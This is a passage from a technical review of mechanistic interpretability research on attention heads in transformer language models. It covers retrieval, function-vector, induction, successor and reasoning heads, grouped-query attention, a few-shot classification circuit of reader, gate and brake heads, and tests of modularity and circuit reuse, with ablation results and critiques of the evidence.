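A head counted as a retrieval head if it scored at least 0.01, a tenth of the 2024 threshold. By this standard, 203 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B were retrieval heads in at least one of five languages, and 117 were in all five.

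### Heads that retrieve without copying

The copy score can miss a head even within one language. Suppose a long text includes "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question is which character has been to Paris. As the model writes "Yuki", a head attends to "Tower". The two tokens differ, so this doesn't raise the head's score. But the head may still supply the name, because an earlier head may have moved information about Yuki into the residual stream at "Tower".

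Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score what the head writes instead. For each position j, their method (LOCOS) calculates

contribution_j = α_j × u · (W_O v_j)

where α_j is the attention to that position, W_O v_j is what the head would write from it at full attention, and u is the unembedding vector of the answer token. This is the head's direct contribution to the answer's logit, divided among the positions it reads. In their illustration, head A gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Head B gives it only 0.08 and adds 1.3. A method that ranks heads by attention would choose A, and LOCOS chooses B.

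The score is the needle's total contribution minus that of an average stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. Suppose the needle has 12 tokens and contributes 4.7, while the other 2,988 tokens contribute a total of 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head then scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The subtraction filters out heads that raise the logit of "Yuki" regardless of which tokens they attend to.

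Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few words with the needle. The best head's copy score was 0.97 on the ordinary needle test but 0.03 on NoLiMa. Part of this drop may come from how the score is calculated. If it is still divided by the length of the whole needle, a one-word answer can get only a small fraction of the maximum score.

The ablations are better evidence. Qwen3-8B normally scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Removing the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced this to 0.000, while removing the top 50 heads by copy score reduced it only to 0.292. Without the LOCOS heads, the model still did about as well on arithmetic and on facts it had memorised. Removing heads that raised the answer's logit mainly from outside the needle did no more harm than removing random heads, so the drop isn't simply due to removing heads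 that support the right token.

LOCOS's advantage was less clear in other models. Gema and colleagues compared it with a version that made the same subtraction but used only attention. In three of six models, removing the heads LOCOS found did more damage than removing those the attention-only version found. The two methods did about equally well in two models, and the attention-only version did better in Gemma 3 27B. Removing the LOCOS heads also harmed literal retrieval in five models, so these heads are not used only for non-literal retrieval.

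Because LOCOS measures only direct contributions, it can miss a head that affects the output through later heads. In Qwen3-8B, only two of the top ten heads by LOCOS were also in the top ten by activation patching. The ablations are evidence that the 50 heads matter as a group, but not that each one does.

### Heads that carry a summary of a task

A model that reads "hot: cold, big: small, wet:" can infer that it should give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few heads carry a summary of the inferred task, which researchers can extract and add to another prompt.

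1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of the task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts whose example answers are shuffled. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
4. For the chosen task, add together the average outputs of the kept heads. This sum is the function vector.
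5. Add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

Without any examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, averaged 5.5% accuracy on six tasks. Adding function vectors from ten of its 448 heads raised this to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, vectors from 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences, such as one that begins to define a word.

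Adding a function vector in the late layers had little effect, so the vector seems to start a computation in the layers that follow rather than contain the answer itself. In Quirke's experiments, a function vector could supply a missing instruction but not override one already in the prompt.

Later work has changed how researchers extract the vectors. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended the procedure from example prompts to other kinds of task prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) dropped the shuffled prompts and ranked heads by how far their outputs deviate from a prediction based on averages. This method takes one run per prompt.

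### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, which resembles what induction heads do. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two groups were mostly different heads. They compared the top 2% of heads by each score in 12 models, released between 2019 and 2023, with up to 7 billion parameters. In seven models the groups had no heads in common, and in the rest they overlapped by 5–15%. The scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores.

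Removing induction heads can give misleading results because it also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed each type of head while sparing the top heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy on tasks learned from ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads this way still lowered accuracy substantially.

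However, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used in 2022, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This was true in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads therefore seem to help a model use a long text to predict what comes next, while function-vector heads seem to help it infer a task from examples. Researchers had called both abilities in-context learning.

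The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their effect on example-based tasks but chose induction heads by their attention on random tokens. They measured accuracy on tasks they hadn't used to choose the heads, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Heads can also move from one group to another during training. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the function-vector mechanism, but they didn't test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

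### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or one number into the next. The transformation happens in the OV circuit, so a test for copying would miss it. Gould and colleagues found that these heads rely on "mod 10" features, which represent a number's remainder after division by 10, in models of different designs and sizes. The heads also helped the models predict real examples of succession in their training data. (Some of them do other jobs as well.)

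A successor head usually attends to the current item, but this pattern doesn't reliably identify the role. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models that each continued 76–81% of the sequences correctly. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the top candidates gave at least 78% of their attention to the current token. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate, L3H5, gave 91% to the previous token and 7% to the current one. To know whether L3H5 is a successor head, researchers would have to test what it writes.

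### Heads for logical reasoning

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied prompts such as "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", where the model has to answer "True" or "False" immediately. They describe three roles:

- splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between statements;
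- transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, gather information within a statement and move it to the statement's last token;
- fact-retrieval heads, from the middle layers onwards, attend from the expression or the question back to the words "True" and "False".

To assign the roles, they first kept the heads whose removal most reduced support for the right answer. They then combined six measurements of each head's attention into three scores. The score for fact retrieval, for example, is

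(f + 0.20 t + 0.08 s) − (0.20 i + 0.15 b + 0.10 e)

where f, i and b measure attention to facts, within a statement and to boundaries, t is the largest single attention weight, e is how spread out the attention is, and s is how stable the pattern is across prompts. Each head gets the role with the highest score. The rule has no category for heads that fit none of the roles, so finding heads with these labels in every model is weak evidence that the roles exist there. In Qwen3-8B it labelled 370 heads, about a third of the model.

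Ablation is a better test. The table shows how removing heads from Qwen3-14B changed the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.

| Heads removed | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Top heads from all roles | Random heads without a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.39 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | −0.62 | +0.05 |
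| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | −0.81 | +0.04 |

The labelled heads clearly matter for this task in Qwen3. Chen, Yan and colleagues report that fact-retrieval heads consistently matter at least as much as transmission heads, but the first two rows contradict this. The labels are based on attention patterns, and the ablation shows only that the heads contribute, not that each group does what its name suggests.

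The roles are much less distinct in the other models. Llama 3.1 8B started at only 60.2% accuracy, and removing eight heads reduced this to about 55% for more than one role. Removing 64 left it there, so the test could not separate the roles. Removing eight transmission heads or eight splitting heads reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy from 99.4% to below 50%, but removing random heads also reduced it severely. The attention patterns recur across the three families, but only the Qwen3 results are good causal evidence that these heads are special.

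### How grouped-query attention affects concentration

Some of these groups have dozens of heads, while Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports models in which removing a single head almost destroys a behaviour. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, a design that most current models use in some form to save memory. In the standard design, each head has its own queries, keys and values. With grouped-query attention, each head keeps its own queries but shares keys and values with its neighbours. Head i uses set number

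g = ⌊i / r⌋, where r = number of heads / number of key–value sets

and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads and four sets in each layer, so r is 7. Heads 0 to 6 share the first set, heads 7 to 13 the second, and so on. Heads that share a set can still attend to different positions, because their queries differ.

Venkatesh compared Pythia, which uses the standard design, with Qwen2.5 and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of each behaviour.

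| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh's text gives eight removals instead of one.)

The counts are not directly comparable, because removing a shared set disables every head that uses it. One removal affects seven heads in Qwen2.5-7B but only one in Pythia. This could account for the whole difference on the IOI task and much of the difference on induction. It can't account for the difference on factual recall, but in the two larger Qwen models the crucial set for that task is in layer 0, as it is for IOI, and damage to the first layer may disrupt nearly everything a model does. Venkatesh's control on the IOI task, which removed a random head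 from a middle layer, doesn't rule this out. The families also differ in their training data and tokenizers, and Venkatesh notes that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

The LOCOS experiments are a useful comparison because all six models use grouped-query attention. Gema and colleagues removed heads by replacing their queries, which heads do not share. After Qwen3-8B lost its top five heads, its retrieval score fell only from 0.401 to 0.321. The task is different, but this suggests that a behaviour can still depend on many heads when they share keys and values. Grouped-query attention also does not determine where the heads are. The ten highest-scoring key–value sets were all in the last quarter of the layers in each Qwen3 model, but in Gemma 3 12B they ranged from the first layer to the last.

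## Roles shared by many weak heads in few-shot classification

A few-shot classification prompt gives a model some labelled sentences and then one without a label. If the labels are arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", the model has to work out what they stand for from the examples. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B do this. Some of the head groups they found resemble those in GPT-2 small, but most are much larger, and removing any one head hardly changes the answer.

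### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a prompt has twelve labelled lines, including "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo". The last line is "I would not go back to that place ->", and the correct label is "bar", which marks complaints. According to Gao and Gao, Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads, produces this answer as follows.

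1. In layers 1 to 9, sixteen duplicate-token heads attend from each label to earlier copies of it, which records that the label has repeated.
2. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty writer heads attend from each label back to its own sentence. At the "bar" after the soup sentence, they write that the sentence was a complaint, so the residual stream there now holds both the label and the sentence's class.
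3. At the final arrow, L22H10 and L23H26 write the class of the new sentence, which is also a complaint.
4. In layers 20 to 23, pooling heads bring the repeat signal to the final arrow. This signal is the gate. It draws the reader heads' attention away from the attention sink at the first token.
5. About ninety reader heads, mainly in layers 21 to 29, attend from the final arrow to the labels of the other complaints and copy "bar".
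6. In layers 30 to 35, copier heads use what the readers have collected to raise the logit of "bar".
7. In layers 22 to 34, 24 brake heads lower the logit of whichever label came last in the examples. They are negative heads.

The readers work like induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence instead of a repeated token.

Earlier papers described parts of this account. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, described three steps in Llama 3 and Falcon models: the model encodes each sentence, merges the result into its label, and copies the labels of sentences similar to the new one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separated heads that attend to the example labels from heads that attend to the new sentence. The heads that attend to the labels were more often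 the same across datasets. Gao and Gao add the gate and the brakes, and test how the label and the class are stored.

### Separating the key from the value

If Gao and Gao are right, the class of a sentence should affect where the readers attend, through their keys, while the label should affect what they copy, through their values.

The test uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. It measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). A margin of 2 nats means that the right label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

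In one kind of pair, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which lowered the margin for the original answer by 7.18 nats in Qwen. In another, they kept the labels but replaced one of six example sentences with a sentence of the other class, so that "foo", for example, now followed a complaint. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Then, in the eight readers with the sharpest attention, they patched either the keys or the values at the labels from the changed prompt into the original.

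| Patched at the labels | Labels exchanged | One sentence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | +0.56 | −0.55 |
| Values | −2.16 | +0.10 |

Exchanging the labels lowers the margin through the values, and changing a sentence lowers it through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08, so the readers respond to the class and not to the particular words. (Gao and Gao also credit the keys in layers 21 to 29 with 2.35 of the 2.87 nats, but their appendix gives that figure for keys and values together.)

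Patching both keys and values at the labels in every layer would have been too broad to show anything. The two prompts are identical except at the labels, so this patch reproduces the exchange of labels exactly in any transformer, even one with random weights.

The circuit can only use classes that the model already represents. Gao and Gao found that the models never learned to sort by features such as the third letter of a word, however many examples they were given. On prompts that sorted by parity, adding a class signal by hand at both the matching labels and the final arrow raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. Adding it in only one place did not help, which fits the idea that the reader heads compare the two.

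### How the gate opens

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would often be wrong. Qwen picks the right label about 20% of the time when each class has one example, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

The gate works through the attention sink, where a reader puts most of its attention when it has nothing to read. Suppose that n of the N labels match the new sentence and have an attention score of L, the other labels score 0, and the sink scores S. The reader's total attention to the matching labels is then

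m = n e^L / ( n e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S )

where r is the contribution of all other tokens. As an invented example, take four labels, two of which match with L = 1, and set r to zero. If the sink scores 3, the matching labels get 5.44 / (5.44 + 2 + 20.09) = 0.20 of the attention and the sink gets 0.73. If the sink's score falls to 0, the matching labels get 0.64 and the sink gets 0.12. The head now reads the labels, although it matches them no better than before.

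Gao and Gao found a direction in the residual stream at the final arrow that separates prompts with a repeated label from prompts without one. They added this direction to prompts without a repeat and measured the effect in the three readers they examined most closely. In these readers, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the matching labels. Before the addition, one of the three, L29H11, put 0.91 of its attention on the sink.

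The gate's inputs and the path from the gate to the answer are only partly known. Removing the sixteen duplicate-token heads moved the signal about halfway to its value on prompts without a repeat, and Gao and Gao could not find the source of the other half. Removing the gate direction from the queries of twenty reader heads undid only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer.

With the constants Gao and Gao fitted, the formula predicted the attention of 127 of 140 heads to within 0.1 on prompts with twelve examples, but it overestimated attention to the matching labels on prompts with eighteen. Each head seems to give the matching labels a roughly fixed total amount of attention. L29H11, for instance, gave a total of 0.18 to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine.

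Gao and Gao also trained small transformers from scratch to find out why a gate forms. No gate appeared when the examples always determined the answer. In another version of the task, the examples were useless unless a label repeated, and a gate appeared in all four models that learned it. This is good evidence that a gate forms when reading the examples would sometimes lead to mistakes, though the models had only 3.4 million parameters and an artificial vocabulary.

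### Strong groups of weak heads

Gao and Gao chose groups of heads using one set of prompts and mean-ablated them on another. As a control, they ablated random heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in margin, in nats.

| Heads removed | Qwen3-4B | Random heads | Llama-3.2-3B | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

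The largest loss from removing a single head in Qwen was 0.14 nats, for L23H26, one of the two heads that write the new sentence's class. The largest loss for a reader head was 0.09. In Llama, removing any single head in the searched layers changed the margin by at most 0.12 in either direction, so a search for individually important heads could easily have missed both groups.

Gao and Gao had ranked heads by the effect of removing each one, so the results on new prompts confirm that many small effects are real but don't establish that all 24 brakes do the same job. The effect of example order is better evidence of a shared role. Qwen's readers favour recent labels, with the last label ahead of the first by 0.5 to 0.85 nats. Without the brakes, the model favours whichever label came last.

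On average, the brakes weaken Qwen's preference for the right label. Its normal margin on these prompts is 0.68 nats, which makes the right label about twice as likely as the wrong one. Without the brakes, the right label would be about eight times as likely, but the answer would depend more on the order of the examples. Gao and Gao expected further training on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, since a preference for the last label does more harm there. The training did not strengthen them, so their origin is unclear.

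Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found late heads that reduce support for the right answer when one example follows a wrong rule. Masking a few of the heads they identified improved performance by more than 10%. Gao and Gao suggest a connection with the brakes, which help to decide between two recent labels, but they did not test whether the heads are the same.

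A head's effect can also depend on the number of examples in the prompt. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced a circuit for abstract rules in three model families and found that contributions per head grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. The circuit was already working when the models still had low accuracy. A head that looks negligible with few examples may therefore matter with more.

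Induction is shared among many heads too, though less evenly. Across the models Wang tested, ablating the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from repeated text. Xu found eleven induction heads in Pythia 410M, but removing just one of them, L11H14, halved the model's performance on induction, a larger effect than any single reader has in Qwen.

### The gain bound

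Gao and Gao argue that the model needs many heads because each one can write only a little of the answer. Suppose a head gives attention m to the matching labels. Let Δx be the difference between the residual streams for the two possible labels, w the direction that raises the right label's logit relative to the wrong one's, and ρ the scale of the final normalisation. The head's direct contribution to the margin is

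m (w · W_OV Δx) / ρ ≤ m ‖w‖ ‖W_OV Δx‖ / ρ

because a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. If no head can contribute more than β and the heads' direct contributions add up to a margin of M, the model needs at least M/β heads.

When Gao and Gao replaced the new sentence with one from the other class, the margin changed by 1.3 nats. No head in Qwen directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a single head could change the margin by at most 0.4 nats, by going from adding 0.2 to subtracting 0.2. The change therefore required at least four heads. In practice, fourteen heads accounted for half of it and 46 for 80%.

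The bound explains why many heads must write the logits, but not why there are so many readers. It applies only to direct contributions to the logits, and readers also act through later components. When Gao and Gao patched in the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the opposite answer, the patch accounted for 60% of the difference between the two prompts. With the labels "quil" and "zorp", about a quarter of the readers' effect went through late attention heads, about 40% went through late MLPs, and the remaining third or so went directly to the logits.

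To test whether a few stronger readers could have the same effect as all twenty, Gao and Gao also multiplied the outputs of L22H20, L24H21 and L29H11 at the final arrow.

| Change to the readers | "foo" and "bar" | "quil" and "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers doubled | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Three random heads doubled | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Other seventeen readers removed | −0.50 | −0.89 |
| Other seventeen removed, three multiplied by four | −0.44 | −0.46 |

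Doubling the output of the three readers helped, so their output is useful. But when the other seventeen were missing, multiplying the three readers' output by four recovered only about half of the loss for "quil" and "zorp" and an eighth for "foo" and "bar". Multiplying it by eight made the result worse. If limited output were the only reason for having many readers, the three should have recovered much more. Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack. Another possibility is that later layers respond badly to such large outputs from a few heads.

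*Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) also reports that even two heads that were useful on every dataset had modest effects on text classification. Doubling L15H3 and L15H14 raised average accuracy from 70.68% to 71.67%, and disabling both lowered it to 66.81%.

### What the named heads can do alone

To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of all the heads they had not named, but only at the final arrow. The rest of the prompt ran normally, including the labels where the writer heads act, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

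The initial set had 67 heads, and a one-by-one search of the remaining heads in layers 0 to 27 added 12. Another 110 heads came from prompts whose labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". The table shows the margins when the replacement outputs came from other prompts with the same pair of labels.

| Heads kept at the final arrow | "foo" and "bar" | "quil" and "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
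| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 79 random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao write that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. This is right for "quil" and "zorp", but for "foo" and "bar" the figures in the table give 49%. (With averages as the replacement, the shares are 77% and 60%.)

The 189-head circuit produces more than twice the intact model's margin, and Gao and Gao treat it as complete in the layers that do the reading. But it is less faithful than the 79-head circuit by the original standard, which is a small gap between circuit and model. For "foo" and "bar", its gap is 0.89 nats, compared with 0.28 for the smaller circuit. The heads it leaves out mostly reduce the margin, so the circuit is sufficient for the task but underrepresents this effect in Qwen.

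These results depend heavily on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao used averages from ordinary text, the margin for "quil" and "zorp" fell to −0.79 with the named heads, −0.83 with random heads and −0.82 with none. The test was useless with these averages because they were so far from the heads' usual outputs on these prompts that the late layers no longer worked normally.

A less obvious mismatch also made the scores misleading, and could raise or lower them. The first version took each replacement from the next prompt in the file, which had the same sentences but a different pair of labels. On prompts labelled "foo" and "bar", the 79 heads then seemed to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats, but with matched labels they fell 0.28 nats short of it. On prompts with meaningful labels, the next prompt sometimes had the two labels swapped, so the replacement supplied evidence for the wrong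 answer.

### What recurs in the other models

All three models separate key from value and have large groups of readers. The named heads alone also reproduce the behaviour in SmolLM3 and Llama, but several links between the groups differ across models.

- Patching the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the opposite answer carried the whole difference in SmolLM3 but only about half of it in Llama.
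- In SmolLM3, part of the readers' effect goes through later heads and MLPs, as in Qwen. In Llama, blocking those routes did not reduce the effect.
- Only Qwen relies on two heads to write the class of the new sentence. The other models spread this step over many heads.
- Llama's gate is weak. It still produced a label on 67% of prompts where no label repeated, compared with 10% for Qwen.
- Removing the duplicate-token heads shifted the gate signal in the expected direction in all three models, but it raised SmolLM3's margin by 0.90 nats. Gao and Gao consider their effect on the answer established only in Qwen.

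The Llama results also show that a standard score can misrepresent a head's role. The sixteen heads with the highest induction scores keep the model's middle-layer readers attending to the sink, and removing those sixteen heads raised the margin by about one nat.

Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a working gate in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The strongest reader's effect fell from 22% of the margin in the smallest model to 15% in the largest, so bigger models seem to spread the reading across more heads. Surprisingly, the five strongest readers and five strongest brakes have the same layer and head numbers in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Xu's small models, by contrast, used different heads for the same task. Gao and Gao can't tell whether the match comes from how Qwen's developers initialised the models, the order of the training data or the task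 itself.

### Whether a population counts as a decomposition

Gao and Gao argue that a population of heads is still a circuit component, because its members read and write in specific directions. For example, 64% of what L22H10 and L23H26 write (measured by squared length) lies in the directions that the reading heads use for matching, compared with 4% for a random set of directions of the same size. They recommend stating whether a few heads or a population performs each step of a circuit.

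A role can also be spread across many neurons and still be understandable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

Deciding which heads belong to a population is difficult. Gao and Gao's searches added heads whose removal lowered the margin by more than 0.03 nats, and a different cut-off would give a different list. The list also depends on the labels. Many more heads help copy the answer when the labels are "animal" and "food" than when they are "foo" and "bar". The additional heads attend to the labels in the same way in both cases, but removing any one of them has almost no effect with "foo" and "bar".

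Researchers also cannot work out what a population of heads does by adding up the effects of its members. When Gao and Gao removed all the heads they had not yet named in layers 22 and 23, the margin for "quil" and "zorp" fell by 0.36 nats, although the effects of removing them one at a time added up to a fall of only 0.01. Heads whose removal on its own had raised the margin no longer made a difference once the others were gone.

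The circuit is a convincing division of the task into steps, but only some of those steps can be cleanly assigned to individual heads. Saying that L23H26 writes the class of the new sentence is informative, because removing that head has a measurable effect and later heads use its output. Calling one of ninety heads a reader mostly describes where it attends. The direction that a population of heads uses can be more helpful than a list of its members for predicting or changing the model's behaviour. In all four sizes of Qwen3, subtracting the gate direction at the final arrow lowered the margin on prompts with repeated labels by 0.69 to 1.35 nats, without removing any heads.

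## Whether head groups are separate and reusable modules

Gao and Gao found the reader and brake heads of Qwen3-4B using few-shot classification prompts. Whether those heads form a module depends partly on what they do in other tasks. Researchers call a head group modular if it has one or more of three properties, and each property needs its own test:

- separability: removing the group harms only the abilities that need its job;
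- reuse: the group does the same job in other tasks;
- independence: each head keeps its role whichever other heads are active.

A group can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, if name movers also copy colours, removing them will harm a task about colours. This is evidence of reuse and shouldn't count against separability. A fair test of separability should use tasks that don't require what the group does, but it is often hard to know in advance which tasks those are.

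### Removing one ability at a time

The four layer-0 heads that retrieve the code word in Xu's small model are close to separable. Partway through training, zeroing them cut accuracy on the code-word task from 98% to 40% but raised the loss on general text only from 3.47 to 3.57. Zeroing four other heads in the layer raised it to 3.51, and zeroing all 16 raised it to 4.10, so most of the layer's contribution on general text comes from the twelve heads outside the code-word group. But Xu added the code-word task to the training artificially, and it may have less in common with ordinary text than most abilities do.

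Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a broader test on five models from 2024 and 2025 with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each prompt, they used attribution scores to pick the top 10% of components, counting each head and each whole MLP as one component. A task's circuit was the set of components picked on at least half of its prompts. They then zeroed each circuit and calculated

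specificity gap = drop on task A without A's circuit − average drop on task A without another task's circuit

Removing a different task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as removing its own. The average gap between the two was only 0.7 percentage points with one attribution method and 5.4 with another. A large gap would mean that a task's own circuit matters more to it than the other circuits do.

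This result is weaker evidence about heads than it seems, because many of the circuits consisted largely of MLPs. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits found with the first method. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLPs and three heads. One of the heads, L4H10, mostly attends to the attention sink at the first token. The other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the current task, so they may do general work. Removing a whole MLP is likely to harm many abilities, whether or not the model's head groups are separable.

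Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but varied a lot from prompt to prompt. The neurons selected for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt, compared with 78–89% in circuits made of whole components.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a clear separation between broad kinds of task. They studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores, then measured how replacing those neurons' activations affected every other task.

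| Source of the replaced neurons | Average accuracy drop on tasks of the same kind | On tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Tasks of the same kind also share vocabulary, which might explain some of the pattern. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents word meanings but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the neurons for language were separate from those for reasoning, but the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. This is good evidence that large models have separable groups of neurons. The experiments did not include attention heads, so head groups could still overlap across all four kinds of task.

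### Names and colours in GPT-2 medium

Early evidence that models reuse head groups comes from GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers of 16 heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the model's IOI circuit with its circuit for the Colored Objects task. A typical prompt lists a green pen, a red cup and a brown ball on a table, then ends with a question about the cup's colour. One solved example comes first, to show that the answer should be a colour.

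The two tasks look different, but both require the model to copy one item from a list in the prompt. With path patching, Merullo and colleagues traced three steps for the colours:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "cup" has appeared before.
2. Three "content gatherer" heads, L11H6, L11H7 and L12H15, attend from the final token to the question and bring information about the cup to that token.
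3. Mover heads attend to the colours and copy one of them.

When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing among three colours would give.

GPT-2 medium uses largely the same heads on the IOI task as on the colour task to detect the repeat and copy the answer. Between these steps, the IOI circuit uses S-inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, while the colour circuit uses content gatherers to steer them towards the right colour. The two circuits contain 32 heads in total and share 25 of them (78%). The other seven are the three content gatherers, three S-inhibition heads (L12H3, L13H4 and L13H13) and a negative head, L19H1.

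Li and Subramani object that overlap alone doesn't show that two tasks share an algorithm, because the shared components might be needed for every task. Merullo and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also traced how GPT-2 medium picks a plausible end year for an event. Only 4 of the 18 components in that circuit were also in the Colored Objects circuit, and only 3 were in the IOI circuit. Both overlaps would be below 10% if calculated as a share of the combined circuits, as the 78% was. The heads that IOI and Colored Objects share are therefore not simply heads that GPT-2 medium needs for every task. But the year task depends mostly on MLPs, so the low overlap is unsurprising.

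A stronger test is whether the heads affect one another in the same way in both tasks. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours instead of focusing on the two wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, and the negative head L19H1, to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

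| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| L19H1 | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The gains overstate what the model could do unaided, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the two wrong colours. Since L19H1 is a negative head, making it attend to the wrong colours was almost certain to help.

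The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. After the change to the S-inhibition heads, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, their attention to the right one rose by 2.7%, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. So the connection from S-inhibition heads to movers works for colours as it does for names, even though GPT-2 medium uses it poorly. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for the S-inhibition heads to use.

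### Heads that learn to add one

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) found a reusable group of heads in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B from 2024. They gave it sums in which every answer was one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". A model that picks up the pattern answers 7.

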